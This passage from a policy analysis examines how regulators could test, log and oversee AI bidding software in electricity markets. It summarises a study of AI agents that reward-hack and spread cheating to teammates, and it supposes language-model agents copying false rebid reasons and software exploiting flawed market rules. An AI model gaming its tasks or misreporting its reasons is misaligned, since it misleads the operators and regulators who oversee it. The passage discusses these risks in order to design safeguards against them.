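A regulator could also require providers to test software in a simulated market before it bids for a real plant. The simulations described earlier suggest running the software first against rivals that bid their true costs, which makes its best possible bid easy to calculate, and then against copies of itself. The tester could also force one copy to undercut the others to see whether they punish it.

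The tester can also plant a flaw in the market rules, such as California's old formula for make-whole payments, and see whether the software exploits it. Other runs should cover conditions that will be rare in training, such as a suspended market, a price stuck at its cap or a forecast that stops arriving.

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), guidance from Britain's energy regulator, accepts that nobody can fully test or explain an AI system. Even if software gets through 3,000 independent simulated evenings without a serious failure, a tester can be only about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At that rate, 100 such agents running every evening could still have about 36 serious failures a year. The calculation assumes that the simulated evenings resemble real ones.

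Ofgem's *AI Technical Sandbox* (2026) proposes a 12-month pilot in which companies could test AI systems under regulatory oversight before using them. A sandbox like this could give small providers access to a realistic market model they could not afford to build. But providers would learn to pass fixed test scenarios, so the regulator would have to keep some secret.

### Agents that pass alone and fail together

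Testing each program separately can miss problems that appear only when programs run together. In the earlier example of a loop between price and demand, the market was stable as long as devices responded by less than 10 MW for each dollar. Suppose three providers each apply to run a fleet that responds by 4 MW per dollar. With any one fleet, each price swing is 40% as large as the one before, so all three pass. When all three run together, the response is 12 MW per dollar, and each swing is 20% larger than the one before.

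The operator could avoid this by dividing the 10 MW limit among the providers, or by testing each new fleet in a simulation that includes all the existing ones. It would have to repeat either method after updates. The UK government gives the example of a routine update that subtly changes how storage runs across a whole region. Such an update could invalidate the tests of every other fleet there, even though their software had not changed.

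Software that bids honestly against simulated rivals may still coordinate with a real competitor, especially one that uses the same model. The CMA cites research in which more numerous and varied agents reduced the risk of collusion. A regulator that approved one well-tested program for all bidders could eliminate that variety.

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other after passing their tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six leading AI models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and have the result accepted. Rejecting the teammate's result did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour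 cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Most battery software could not pick up the habit this way, because an optimiser that works from price forecasts does not look at how another agent solved a problem. The result is more relevant to a provider that runs a team of language-model agents with shared notes. If one agent recorded that a false rebid reason had gone unchallenged and made money, the others might copy it. Agents working for rival companies are not teammates, and published bids would show them much less of what a competitor had done. Vaid's percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how often bidding software would cheat.

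The finding about rejection may still matter to operators because they tend to respond to an exploit by blocking it. JPMorgan's traders moved on to other strategies when California blocked their first one. If agents behave similarly, a provider that discovers one cheating should cancel the bid and also check the other agents on the team and the notes they share.

### Limits on one provider's share

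A regulator could also limit how much capacity one provider controls. Eschenbaum's threshold of about 30% is an obvious starting point, but it applies to batteries with capacity priced near the clearing price, and that group changes from one interval to the next. Suppose a region has 2,000 MW of batteries and one provider runs 500 MW, or 25%. At 6 pm, most of the others are empty or already running, and only 400 MW remains near the clearing price. If the provider controls 240 MW of that, its share is 60%. A 30% limit on total capacity would not catch this, and providers could not plan around a limit that changed every five minutes.

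A limit could also force owners to give up the software that works best for them. The provider might evade it by licensing the same code to a second company, and the batteries would be just as likely to act in unison. To prevent this, the rule would have to count shared code, forecasts and settings instead of company names.

A less drastic option is for the provider to keep its customers separate. Each owner's battery would have its own copy of the software, which would have no access to other customers' data and an objective that included only that owner's profit. Abada and Lambin found that independent algorithms worked better than a single one for many small batteries. Separation would address competition better than stability, however, because customers could still react together to the same forecast.

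### Logs, a responsible person and a fallback bid

Most of these checks depend on good records. A useful log would contain the software version, the forecasts and battery levels the software used, the owner's settings, the bid the software chose and any change a person made. Without the version number, an investigator could not rerun the program that made the bid. The log would be large, but cheap to store and search.

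Ofgem expects companies to set clear lines of accountability for AI. A named person cannot review a bid every three minutes, and the UK government warns that people may remain formally responsible for decisions they cannot meaningfully examine. Companies could more realistically make that person responsible for the software's limits, tests and updates, and give them the authority to switch it off.

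Switching off a bidding agent safely takes some planning. If a battery withdraws its bids, the grid loses power it may need. If a fault made all the Australian batteries on Tesla's software withdraw while discharging at full power, other plants would have to replace as much power as several large coal units produce. Repeating the last bid is also unsafe, because a battery that keeps selling at the same price may soon be empty.

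A better fallback would finish the current dispatch instruction and then follow a simple schedule prepared that morning, with prices based on the energy left in the battery. Batteries should switch to this fallback at slightly different times. Providers would need to practise using it, since a fallback that nobody has used may fail when it is needed. The UK government warns that one cloud company might support both the system operator and major generators. If that cloud failed, a fallback running on it would fail along with the main system, so the fallback should run at the plant.

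### What Britain is considering

In September 2026, the British government published Yu's review, which makes recommendations in four areas, including clear governance for increasingly autonomous grid software. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports that the review also calls for a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network. The review recommends that operators use continuous risk assessments instead of fixed worst-case scenarios to run the grid by 2035 and to plan it by 2036.

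At the same time, the UK government opened a call for evidence, which closed on 6 November. It describes a possible scenario in which an AI agent represents every asset on the system. Agents for generators, batteries and customers would agree among themselves how to keep a line from filling up, whereas today an operator might tell a wind farm to cut its output once the line is full. The government presents the scenario as a test of current arrangements, not as a forecast or a goal.

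The call for evidence asks how to assure a whole system as well as individual programs, and whether features such as dispatch intervals would hold back agents that coordinate at machine speed. Removing those intervals would be risky with bidding software, because dispatch at fixed times lets the operator check all bids against the network's limits. Agents that made their own arrangements between intervals would need some other check, and their negotiations would be hard to distinguish from collusion. The government also suggests running new systems alongside human operators before giving them control, and transferring responsibility gradually.

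In May 2026, Ofgem considered existing regulation appropriate for governing AI. It asked for views on testing and evaluation in *AI assurance* (2026), which introduced no new requirements. It then proposed good practice guidance in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. Guidance could encourage logging and testing, but would not by itself create a new offence for Ofgem to enforce. The government's strategy for AI in energy may lead to changes in the law, but energy minister Martin McCluskey said in September that the strategy would appear in 2027 (*Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*).

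### The case for waiting

Rules made too early could cost more than the harm they prevent. If auditing cost $100,000 a year for each of the 52 batteries in Eschenbaum's study, the total would be $5.2 million, almost as much as the $5.5 million a year that the study attributes to shared software. Rod Sims, then head of Australia's competition regulator, took a similar view in 2017, saying "let's wait and see" about robots that learn to collude.

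Chan argues that Australia should not wait, because the possible losses are much larger than the cost of the audits. The NEM traded A$18.6 billion of electricity in 2019, so collusion that raised prices by only 1% would cost buyers A$186 million a year. If the audits could prevent such collusion, they would be worth $5.2 million if its chance exceeded about 3% a year. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. Chan also cites the economist Ulrich Schwalbe, who thinks that algorithms are unlikely to collude widely without communicating.

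The fixed cost of an audit would fall hardest on small companies. At average revenue of $150,000 per MW, a $200,000 audit would take 27% of a 5 MW battery's annual revenue but less than 0.3% of a 500 MW battery's. Charging the provider instead would spread the cost over all its customers, but it would also make it harder for a new provider to compete with Tesla or Fluence. A regulator could ask every provider to register and keep logs, and require full audits only from those with a large share of a region's batteries.

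Delay also does harm if it keeps useful software out of the market. The Texas studies suggest that software could lower production costs by helping small firms bid better. Xinhua reports that an AI tool from the start-up Open Climate Fix halved the British operator's solar forecasting errors and saves £30 million a year in reserves. That tool does not bid, but broad rules for AI in electricity could delay both forecasting and bidding software. Frontier Economics lists better trading among the benefits of AI in its *Response to Ofgem's call for input on AI assurance* (2026), while accepting that some uses carry more risk.

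Unclear rules can also slow adoption. In *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, Yu (2026) found from about 80 survey responses and more than 40 interviews that uncertainty about testing and accountability makes companies cautious even when the technology is ready. Yu also warns that autonomy without safety and assurance frameworks creates new risks. A short, clear list of duties might therefore slow adoption less than a long period without any.

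The argument for waiting is weakest for record-keeping. A regulator that designs a better audit in 2028 can apply it to bids from 2026 only if providers have kept the forecasts and software versions behind those bids.
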